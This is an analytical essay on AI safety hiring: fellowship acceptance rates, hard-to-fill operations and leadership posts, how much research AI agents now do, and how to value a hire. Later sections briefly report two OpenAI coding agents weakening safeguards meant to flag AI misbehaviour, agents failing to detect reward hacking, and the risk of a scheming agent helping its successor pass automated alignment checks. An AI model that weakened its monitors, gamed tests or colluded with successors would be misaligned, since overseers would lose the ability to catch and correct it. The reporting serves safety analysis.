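About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. That April, people complained in at least three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum about how hard it was to hire operations staff and fieldbuilders. Most of the applicants MATS rejected had trained for work other than operations or fieldbuilding.

The fullest overview of the problem is a late April 2026 review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the reviewer's own unpublished research, yet some leave places empty. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on MATS and a few grantmakers.

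### From a first course to a first job

Many applicants begin with an introductory course such as BlueDot's. According to 80,000 Hours, about one in seven of BlueDot's 7,000 students now works full-time in AI safety, though this figure doesn't show how many of the others wanted to do so.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Several said that for jobs outside technical research, someone with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Aspiring researchers usually apply for a fellowship next.

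The programmes reported the rates below, except for the Anthropic and part-time figures, which cleverhack takes from a guide published in May 2026. Pivotal says its rate is typically around 3%.

| Programme | Share of applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 5.5% |
| Pivotal | About 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About 1.6% |
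| GovAI | About 0.5% |
| Part-time remote programmes | About 20% |

An applicant's overall chances are better than these rates suggest, because one person can apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people each apply to five programmes and 2,000 of them get a place, the programmes accept 4% of applications but 20% of people. Many people also give up partway through an application, and about 7% of those who completed every stage for MATS's summer 2025 programme got in.

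Applying takes a lot of time. One unsuccessful applicant to MATS reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) spending 22 hours on it: four on the general form, 13 on applications to individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If all 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 spent four hours on the form, and the 600 or so who reached the last stage each spent another 15 on the coding test and mentor applications, they spent nearly 18,000 hours in total. That is about ten years of one person's work, and almost a third of the time the 120 fellows would spend on research in twelve weeks.

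### How many fellows find work in the field?

In 2026, MATS advertised that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By December, its figure was 75% for alumni who finished before 2026. The second group includes more recent alumni, who have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't prove that jobs have become scarcer.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar rate, around 80%, across nine fellowships including MATS. Clay looked at 647 people who mentioned one of these fellowships on LinkedIn. They may be half of all alumni or fewer, and alumni who left the field may be less likely to mention their fellowship. Clay also had no fixed definition of AI safety work and describes the result as a rough indication.

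About 11% of these people went on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS but 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Someone who goes from one fellowship to the next may count as working in AI safety without ever having had a job in it.

MATS has advantages that most programmes lack. It is among the best known, its fellows work full-time with mentors from the major labs, and about 75% of them continue into the funded extension. A part-time remote programme that accepts a fifth of its applicants can't offer much of this, so its placement rate is probably lower.

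It is also unlikely that 80% of fellows across all programs find work in the field. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships in 2026 did, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. McAleese counted only 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. He probably missed hundreds, and some people finish two fellowships in a year, but these don't seem enough to explain the gap.

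Even an accurate placement rate would not show how much difference a fellowship made. MATS reports that in a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, 32 said the programme had helped them by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. A stronger CV helps one applicant beat another, but the field gains only if the employer chooses a better person as a result.

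### Which posts stay empty

80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys of AI safety employers, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. Both found that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. In the survey of 38 leaders, hard-to-find people included excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI.

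A head of operations or chief operating officer builds the systems an organisation needs to grow. When a research group expands from 10 people to 40, somebody has to decide who manages whom, how to set salaries and how to run hiring. Without someone who does this well, the researchers end up doing it between experiments.

A chief of staff takes over some of a leader's work. One told 80,000 Hours that they had run an important hiring round and drafted public statements, which freed the chief executive to make more urgent decisions.

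Research managers act as Amplifiers. Fellows at MATS estimate that a manager's support lets them get 18% more done, and each manager supports about six fellows, so MATS calculates that a manager adds roughly as much as one more fellow would (6 × 18% = 108%). If the fellows' estimate is about right, hiring a manager has an advantage over admitting another fellow, because the extra work doesn't require another mentor.

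Fieldbuilders need to know which skills the field lacks, and almost nobody outside AI safety has done the job before.

The leader of an organisation chooses its strategy, raises its money and takes the blame if it fails. It is unclear whether leaders are scarce. Some organisations have reportedly spent a long time looking for one. In others, a researcher takes over out of a sense of duty, which fills the post and hides any shortage.

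Research training does not obviously prepare people for these jobs. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, examined three years of adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours had labelled 52% of the 349 leadership posts as needing management skills. Only 8.6% had the label for research skills, compared with 43% of all the adverts. The labels cover only the main skills for each post, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

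Most training programmes nevertheless produce researchers. In spring 2026, the organisers of a new programme for generalists (people who run operations, programmes or organisations and do no research) counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, which they expected to train around 300 people that year. They also reported that an advert for a researcher often attracts dozens of qualified people, while one for a generalist may attract hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. The comparison is based on their own experience and what other organisations told them, and they had a programme to promote.

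MATS found that research employers prefer senior people. Employers in policy and communications also wanted people who could lead work independently, according to BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

### Why experienced outsiders struggle to get in

A manager who ran a charity's operations while it grew from 20 staff to 100 might apply to be head of operations at an AI safety organisation, write a few short answers about AI, and get a vague rejection. 80,000 Hours says this often happens because the applicant hasn't shown enough understanding of AI safety or the organisation's goals.

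Employers have reasons to want staff who already understand AI safety. An organisation that expects AI to transform the world within five years may want to spend its reserves quickly, which would look reckless to a manager from an ordinary charity. A head of operations may also have to stand in for the chief executive, and busy staff have little time to teach a new colleague the basics.

It is less clear how long the learning takes. Two people trying to move into the field from management jobs gathered the views of seven leaders of AI safety organisations or teams. Several thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks, while a newcomer to management would need years to develop the same judgement. One employer had hired somebody with no AI safety experience who soon made a large difference. A critic doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

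Why a post stays empty probably depends on the job. Someone who chooses which research projects to support needs a view on how soon AI will surpass humans, but an accountant can run a payroll without one. Employers who demand the same knowledge for both jobs will reject good accountants.

Outsiders also lack contacts, and employers in the same interviews said they mostly found generalists through people they already knew. A parent with a demanding job can't easily spend weekends at conferences to meet those people. Newcomers may also care a great deal about the field's aims but describe them in unfamiliar words, which employers can mistake for a lack of commitment.

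Organisations often choose between a committed junior and an experienced outsider, and many train and promote the junior. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several years less management experience from a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy.

Juniors promoted to management learn by making mistakes that waste their colleagues' time. At one six-year-old organisation, a staff member had to track down former employees to find out how it had made past decisions, because nobody had kept records. An experienced manager might have prevented this. Nobody seems to have compared how promoted juniors and experienced hires turn out as managers.

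### Three possible explanations

Nick (2026) asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why organisations with money didn't create more jobs if the problems were urgent and so many strong candidates wanted to help. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills and knowledge a post requires. He added that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more people.

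Nick answered that funders should then pay for more managers and training. He also pointed out that technology companies had hired quickly during the pandemic and accepted people who weren't a perfect fit. Many of those companies later laid off thousands of staff, so they are a poor model for a small charity. But his first point is a good one, because a shortage of managers is a reason to find and train more.

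The dispute involves three explanations, and each would lead to different results if somebody tested it.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few good applicants | Ask experienced managers from other fields to judge a sample of rejected applications | They agree that hardly anyone could do the job |
| Poor selection | Admit a few people at random from just below the cut-off, without telling their supervisors | They do about as well as the others |
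| Organisations unable to grow | Pay for an extra manager at some organisations and not at others | Those with the extra manager hire more people |

Nobody has published results from tests like these in AI safety, but weaker evidence points to different explanations for different jobs. If dozens of qualified people apply for one research post, the main limit is the number of posts, which fits MATS's finding that senior researchers can't supervise any more juniors. If almost no qualified people apply to be a head of operations, a shortage of qualified people looks like the better explanation. But employers decide who counts as qualified, and their requirements include a strong commitment to the cause and knowledge of the field. If they set those requirements too high, the apparent shortage is partly a result of their own criteria.

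### How well can anyone pick the right people?

MATS (2026) analysed several rounds of its own selection process. Applicants to its technical projects had usually taken a timed programming test from CodeSignal. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score 70 to 78% of the time. But MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the scores did not predict how highly mentors later rated the fellows.

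MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the test with applicants' education, experience and, for the two later groups, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three groups of 55 to 67 fellows. The true figures may be lower, because a model that uses several variables on so few people will fit some of the variation by chance.

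The programming test may still be useful despite these results, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and those with weak test scores must have impressed someone in another way. Similarly, height helps people get onto a professional basketball team but may not predict who the best player on the team is. MATS did find that its overall application score was good at identifying applicants whom no mentor would want. The ratings are also imperfect, since a mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

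Other fields have the same difficulty. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues also studied only people who had been admitted, in this case to programmes that train people as both doctors and scientists. Nothing in their applications predicted how the students performed or how much research they did later, even when the study compared the top and bottom fifths.

Employers often test their hiring methods against the wrong outcome. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* analyzes 85 applicants for a programming job at the Centre for Effective Altruism to find what predicted who would pass each stage of hiring. The results show what the employer liked, but not who would have done the job well.

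If selection is this uncertain, programmes must be turning away many people who would have done well. Suppose a fellowship accepts the top 3% of applicants by score, and the scores explain a quarter of the variation in how well people would perform. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a random person from the next 3% would outperform a random fellow about 41% of the time. The fellowship could double in size with little loss of quality if it had enough supervisors.

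By the same calculation, leaving fellowship places empty is hard to justify, because the best rejected applicants are probably almost as good as the last ones accepted. An empty place is better than a weak fellow only if the fellow would waste a great deal of a mentor's time. Leaving a head of operations post empty for a few months is easier to defend, because that person's mistakes affect the whole organisation.

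### Sharing assessments

Employers could share the work of assessing applicants. If 300 people apply to the same eight organisations, separate hiring rounds require 2,400 first assessments, while a shared round requires 300. The company Triplebyte did this for programmers, interviewing each one once and sending the results to many employers. It eventually went out of business, so shared assessments may be hard to fund.

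A shared score also spreads one assessor's mistakes, so an applicant they underrate would lose all eight chances at once. Teams also want different things. At MATS, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on the oversight and control of AI systems cared more about software engineering and working with people. It would be safer for organisations to share an applicant's work and a mentor's written assessment, and let each employer judge for itself.

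Programmes could refer some applicants to each other with almost no effort. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and other programmes could invite those who agreed to share their details straight to an interview. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct rejected applicants to other opportunities. Neither idea would create new places, but both could keep a good applicant from giving up.

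A shared list would still miss many suitable people. When 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers, about half of the people who get the job were never in its database.

### Trying people out

Some employers suggested four-week trials to MATS. These would let employers watch candidates do the job, which seems likely to predict performance better than a timed programming test, though nobody has published a comparison in AI safety. Trials also take up supervisors' time, so they work best for the last few candidates.

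A full-time trial favours people who can afford to leave their job. In the discussion with Nick, one person with small children and a demanding job wrote that they had little time even to apply. Part-time contract work would suit these applicants better, and several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that organisations use it too little. For example, an experienced manager could redesign an organisation's hiring process over a few weekends, and both sides would learn whether they wanted to keep working together.

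### Training generalists and recruiting managers

Programs have begun to offer placements for generalists. The Generator Residency planned to give 15 to 30 people three months in the summer of 2026 to run a project, such as a conference or a recruitment scheme, with advice from experienced generalists. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders that autumn. These programs give newcomers something to show employers, which they could previously get only by knowing the right people. It is too early to say how many participants will find jobs.

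But a three-month placement can't turn a recent graduate into a head of operations. It should be quicker to recruit people who already manage teams elsewhere and teach them about AI safety. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this takes three months per manager, and that each manager who works out lets the organisation hire five researchers it could not otherwise have managed. Even if only one in three works out, the organisation would add five jobs for every nine months of training. It would also have to count the damage done by the managers who didn't work out.

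Employers could make it easier to hire experienced outsiders by asking for less specialist knowledge at the start. Some already run reading groups and send new staff to conferences. An organisation could also pair an experienced outsider with a junior colleague who knows the field well, so it doesn't need one person with both strengths. The outsider may still have to accept lower pay and less security.

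### Supporting founders

New organisations create jobs, and several incubators give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money. Incubators tend to favour people with a good reputation in the field, which is easiest to earn through research. An excellent manager from another industry may therefore find it as hard to get support for a new organisation as to get a job in an existing one.

There is no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and more founders could worsen other shortages. Ten new organisations with five staff each need ten leaders and ten operations staff, while one organisation that adds 50 staff might need only a few more managers. Grantmakers also have limited time to assess new projects.

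Founders do more to fill the empty posts if they bring in experienced people. According to cleverhack, two new programmes had come out of the Generator Residency by November 2026: a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a programme that helps technical people move into policy work in Washington.

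## How much of this work can AI systems now do?

An organisation that can't fill a post may be able to give part of the job to an AI agent. An agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published estimates of the share of their research that agents do. Much of that research aims to make models more capable, so the estimates are only a rough guide to safety work.

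### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Only tasks that the agent finished without human help count as successes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running finished models and serving them to users.

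The estimates come from tasks that researchers gave to agents in their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

These rates cover only the work that researchers hand over, so they can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose a team gives agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving jobs. At the rates above, 52% succeed. If the team learns to hand over three monitoring jobs for every serving job, 66% succeed. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate in this way.

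A success rate also leaves out the time people spend checking the agent's work. Suppose someone gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand. The agent completes 46, and the person does the other 54 in 162 hours. If checking takes half an hour per task, the total is 212 hours, compared with 300 hours by hand. If checking takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is longer than doing everything by hand. On these assumptions, an agent saves time only if checking time, as a share of the time the task takes by hand, is lower than the agent's success rate. Careful checks could therefore still save time at a success rate of 79%, but not at 25%.

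An agent that gets stuck may need only a hint. OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed that the public should be able to follow figures like these.

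Weighting by time understates the importance of decisions that take little time. An hour spent choosing a research question counts for much less than a week of routine programming, even if a bad choice would waste the whole week. The 26% figure also excludes the time people spent supervising, and Claude may misjudge its own share of the work.

Neither company's figure shows whether research has become faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's investigation of this question at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier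 one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because they get more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power grows as before, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

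Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so if computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour, and finding methods twice as fast takes four times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final estimate is a tenfold gain in labour, which she calls very uncertain.

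Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report suggests a smaller gain. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 1.7 times.

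Making each researcher ten times faster would be more useful than hiring ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it added. Extra staff have to coordinate with each other, as Brooks's programmers did, and speeding up existing researchers avoids that added work. Part of this advantage disappears if each researcher has to coordinate many AI agents instead.

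### Agents that do safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on safety research. Each task was to correct one known fault in a model, such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying prompts designed to get around its rules. Each agent, built with Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model and used the model's scores on safety tests to improve the method over many rounds.

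The best of these methods beat ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. But each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents could try repeatedly. So the experiment doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people given the same opportunities.

Each of the agents' training runs took about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip. If the chip rents for $4 an hour, a hundred runs cost $200, plus the cost of using Claude. The 28 people had up to 224 hours in total. The results suggested that the agents might not need research guidance from experienced people, at least on this task. But the agents had tests to optimise for, and someone still has to check whether a model that scores well also behaves well elsewhere or has only learned to pass the tests.

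Agents need more help when nobody has defined success for them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct agents that create new benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also tested whether agents could identify reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by cheating. Current agents were not good enough at this, so a lab that used them to check each other's work would miss some of the cheating.

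Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* says the test used sessions in which the researcher then chose a wrong direction, so Claude was compared with some of people's worst choices. Anthropic cautioned that Claude had not yet shown that it could identify the most important problems.

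People's advantage over AI systems in research ideas may be shrinking. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about training. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher who had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

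Under some plans, AI agents would eventually do most alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which people and one generation of agents work out how to align the next, with people delegating more each time. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). The plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming either.

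This is weakest-link work, because one wrong judgement can spoil every later round. If each of ten rounds has an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%. The actual risk could be higher, because a scheming agent might help its successor pass.

### When reviewing becomes the limit

Agents reduce the need for people to run experiments. People who can choose good questions and judge the answers become more valuable, because there are more experiments to choose between and more results to judge.

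OpenAI has seen signs of both. Several teams that used to hold sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. But EconoTimes reports that the workweeks OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The increase doesn't prove that agents created a need for more people, but it shows that a company with plenty of agents still wanted more people working on safety.

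A hypothetical team shows how AI agents can shift the limit on output from running experiments to reviewing them. Eight juniors each spend 40 hours a week running experiments, and two seniors each have 20 hours a week to review the results. An experiment takes a junior 20 hours to run and a senior two hours to review, so the team can run 16 a week and review 20. If agents cut the running time to two hours, the juniors can run 160 a week, but the seniors can still review only 20.

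| Situation | Experiments the juniors can run each week | Experiments the seniors can review each week | Experiments finished each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| With agents | 160 | 20 | 20 |
| With agents whose mistakes are harder to spot, so that reviews take three hours | 160 | 13 | 13 |
| With agents, and three juniors do first checks that halve the seniors' time | 100 | 40 | 40 |

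With agents, the team runs each experiment in a tenth of the time but finishes only a quarter more experiments, because the seniors have time to review only 20 a week. One junior could now run all 20, so another junior adds none unless they help with reviewing, while another senior adds ten a week. Before the team had agents, another junior would have added two a week and another senior none. If reviews take three hours because the agents make subtler mistakes, the team finishes fewer experiments than it did without agents.

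In the last row, juniors also check experiments. Three of them spend three hours on each one before it reaches a senior, and two more are enough to run all 40. The team then needs five juniors instead of eight and finishes two and a half times as much work.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from one of its models. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that AI research could face a similar burden of checking. Mathematicians can run many proofs through a proof checker, as Anthropic did with its proofs about software, but no such program can determine whether an experiment has measured deception or something that only looks like it.

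Agents can also be expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that comes to about $550,000, more than METR's highest advertised salary. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models, but a small charity might. Donors could help cover the cost. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend charitable money on AI labour once AI starts improving itself very quickly.

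### Will newcomers still be useful?

The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks. One participant in an online discussion went further and guessed that perhaps half of those who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. This participant would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

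This guess depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly people learn. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and earlier doubled every seven. If a researcher takes three years to train, an AI that starts with two-hour tasks would by then complete tasks 512 times as long at the faster rate, or about half a year's work. At the slower rate, the tasks would be about 35 times as long, or less than two weeks' work. METR also measured mostly tasks with clear answers, and newcomers may fall behind more slowly at other work.

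Others reply that newcomers use the same AI systems and become useful sooner because of them. A newcomer who would once have needed a year to learn to write good experimental code can now have an agent write it. A grantmaker who funds fieldbuilding reports often seeing people, including university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. This is a personal impression, and fieldbuilders have an interest in believing it.

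Others in the discussion doubted that research accounts for most of what people in AI safety achieve. They thought that explaining the risks and helping governments and companies coordinate matter more, and that agents are less of a threat to people who do that work. The participant who made the original guess agreed that it applied much less to policy and communications. But the participant pointed out that people who can't contribute to research may find it harder to get started, because mentors gain little from working with them. They also expected that somebody who manages agents without knowing much about AI safety could soon lose that job to another agent.

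Both sides could be right about different people. An engineer who has spent ten years finding faults in other people's systems could start reviewing agents' work fairly soon. A student who can write simple code but has never designed an experiment can do little that an agent can't.

### Where would the next seniors come from?

If employers stop hiring that student, they save money but will later have fewer experienced reviewers. In the hypothetical field with 100 seniors, 100 junior places open each year and 30 juniors a year become seniors. Suppose ten seniors also leave each year, so the field gains 20. If employers cut the junior places to 25, only seven or eight juniors a year would become seniors, fewer than the ten seniors who leave, and the number of seniors would fall. The effect would take three years to appear, because the juniors already in training would keep finishing.

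The field will lose little by training fewer juniors if AI can do senior work by the time those juniors would have become seniors. Otherwise, it will have more experiments than its senior people can judge, and will have to wait three years for more people who can. Since nobody knows which will happen, it seems sensible to keep training some juniors even where agents are cheaper.

Training for junior researchers would have to change, because a junior who only passes on an agent's results may never develop research taste. Employers could ask juniors to predict each result before the agent runs the experiment, or to repeat a sample of experiments by hand. Both would take time from a senior, who would have to discuss the wrong predictions. But repeating experiments would also catch some of the agents' mistakes, which would offset some of the time spent on training.

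### Work that agents change least

Some jobs need a person who can be held accountable. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic has described a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Answering might take the engineer a minute, but it would make a person accountable if the repair went wrong.

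Access depends on trust in particular people and organisations. An AI agent might have read Anthropic's documents faster than METR's staff did, but it could not have signed a confidentiality agreement or risked its reputation.

The same is true of relationships in politics. An agent can write a good briefing for a legislator in minutes, but so can everyone else's agent. The legislator still has to decide whose briefing to read, and will probably choose someone who has been right before and has kept information confidential.

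Political campaigns also need real supporters. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan, includes letters to elected officials, petitions and testimony at public hearings among its 50 examples. A thoughtful letter used to show that a voter cared enough to spend an evening on it. If an agent can write a thousand of them, a politician has good reason to ignore them all. This could make emails from ControlAI's supporters less effective and in-person visits from constituents more effective.

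Finally, people have to oversee the agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems. The amount of work to oversee is also growing fast. According to OpenAI's November figures, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. If reviewing one of those workdays took an hour, each researcher would spend nearly six hours a day on review. Labs will therefore have to leave most of the reading to automatic monitors, and people will mostly see what the monitors flag.

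Reading flagged cases is easy to divide, so it could employ many people if the labs were willing to show them the records. Testing the monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, needs only a few trusted specialists. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. This will create more jobs that an AI agent can't easily take, but the evaluators will probably come from the same small pool of people that METR is already struggling to hire.

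## How do funders and organisations judge where another person adds value?

When METR hires someone from that small pool, another organisation usually goes without. Whether the field gains depends on how much the person would add at each organisation. Nobody can measure this directly, so funders and employers rely on experts' opinions, what trainees go on to do, and trial periods of a few months.

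### Asking experts

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 54 AI safety experts which kinds of people the field most needed. The 19 who replied most wanted information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Security skills were still in demand by 2026, when nearly half of the AI lab vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board listed them.

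Justen and colleagues warned that the results show only the views of experts well known to their charity's experienced staff, and that respondents filled in the survey quickly. The experts also disagreed widely. Their answers on what share of effective altruism's people and money should go to AI safety ranged from about 20% to 100%. The survey asked which groups deserved more outreach, not how much one more person would add. An expert could want far more security specialists without knowing whether the tenth would be as useful as the first.

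A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment how many extra MATS graduates various things were worth, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median answer for $1 million given to a sensible grantmaker to spend implied that an extra graduate was worth $125,000.

The blogger had rounded this figure to $100,000, but a commenter familiar with MATS said that adding one person to a cohort cost only a quarter or a fifth of that. The lower cost seems to favour growing MATS quickly, although the survey asked about a typical graduate, and another reader pointed out that the next person admitted would probably be weaker. The first commenter replied that mentors want such different things that an extra place may bring in both a new mentor and a fellow who suits them.

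The unit is also unreliable. One reader thought that the best and worst researchers who fitted the survey's description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000. Respondents valued a modest improvement in US AI policy about as much as 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One reader found this absurd, because the US government can make rules that bind all the leading labs. Another would probably have chosen the video makers. People can give exact answers to questions like these even when they disagree about what they are comparing.

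### Following people's careers

Training programmes can count how many former participants work in the field, as MATS does. An early analysis found that 49% of MATS alumni were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. That is 35 people in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. A later comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), apparently from someone at MATS, gave a ratio of eight to one. Careers change, so a count made soon after a programme ends can be too favourable.

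Such counts also don't show whether people joined the field because of the programme. Cost per career change is meant to correct for this by dividing a programme's cost by the number who did. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and 80 of its 100 participants later work in AI safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, each career change cost $50,000. If 75 would have, each cost $200,000. The result depends mostly on how many would have joined anyway, which nobody can observe. The same was true of the estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 for AI Safety Camp.

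Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person's work, so adding up their successes can count one result several times. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research after concluding that nobody was testing models for the kind of deception that worried him most. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but he also credited personal grants, people who urged him to try, and the donors who provided the starting money.

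When someone changes careers, the field they leave also loses their contribution. One of Bergal's readers asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. The doctors' example shows that such moves can work, but it doesn't show how much public health lost when they left.

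Trial hires give more direct evidence. Adam Kaufman worked at Redwood Research during his MATS fellowship, took time off university to stay, and says he needed an internship there to get his job. Max Nadeau went to California to help teach a Redwood course, expecting to stay three days. He stayed six weeks and then became an intern, which is how he met Ajeya Cotra, who later offered him a job at Open Philanthropy. But a trial doesn't show what the runner-up would have done unless the employer tries them out too.

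### One hire in invented units

Suppose a junior researcher would produce 4 units of useful work a year but take up a fifth of the time of a supervisor who produces 10. The organisation would lose 2 units of the supervisor's work, so the junior's marginal value would be 2 units a year.

If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone who added 1.5 units, the counterfactual gain is only 0.5. If the chosen junior is also slightly more reckless, and so one percentage point more likely to cause 50 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.5, which cancels the gain.

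The other jobs these people could have taken also matter. If the junior turned down a post where they would have added 1, and the runner-up finds nothing useful to do, the field ends up 0.5 worse off even without the extra risk.

A head of operations might make 20 researchers, who each produce 5, a tenth more productive. That adds 10 units.

| Hire | Marginal value | Who would have had the job otherwise | Counterfactual gain |
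|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 2 | Someone who adds 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Head of operations for 20 researchers | 10 | Nobody | 10 |
| Head of operations for 20 researchers | 10 | Someone who adds 8 | 2 |
| Head of operations for 5 researchers | 2.5 | Nobody | 2.5 |

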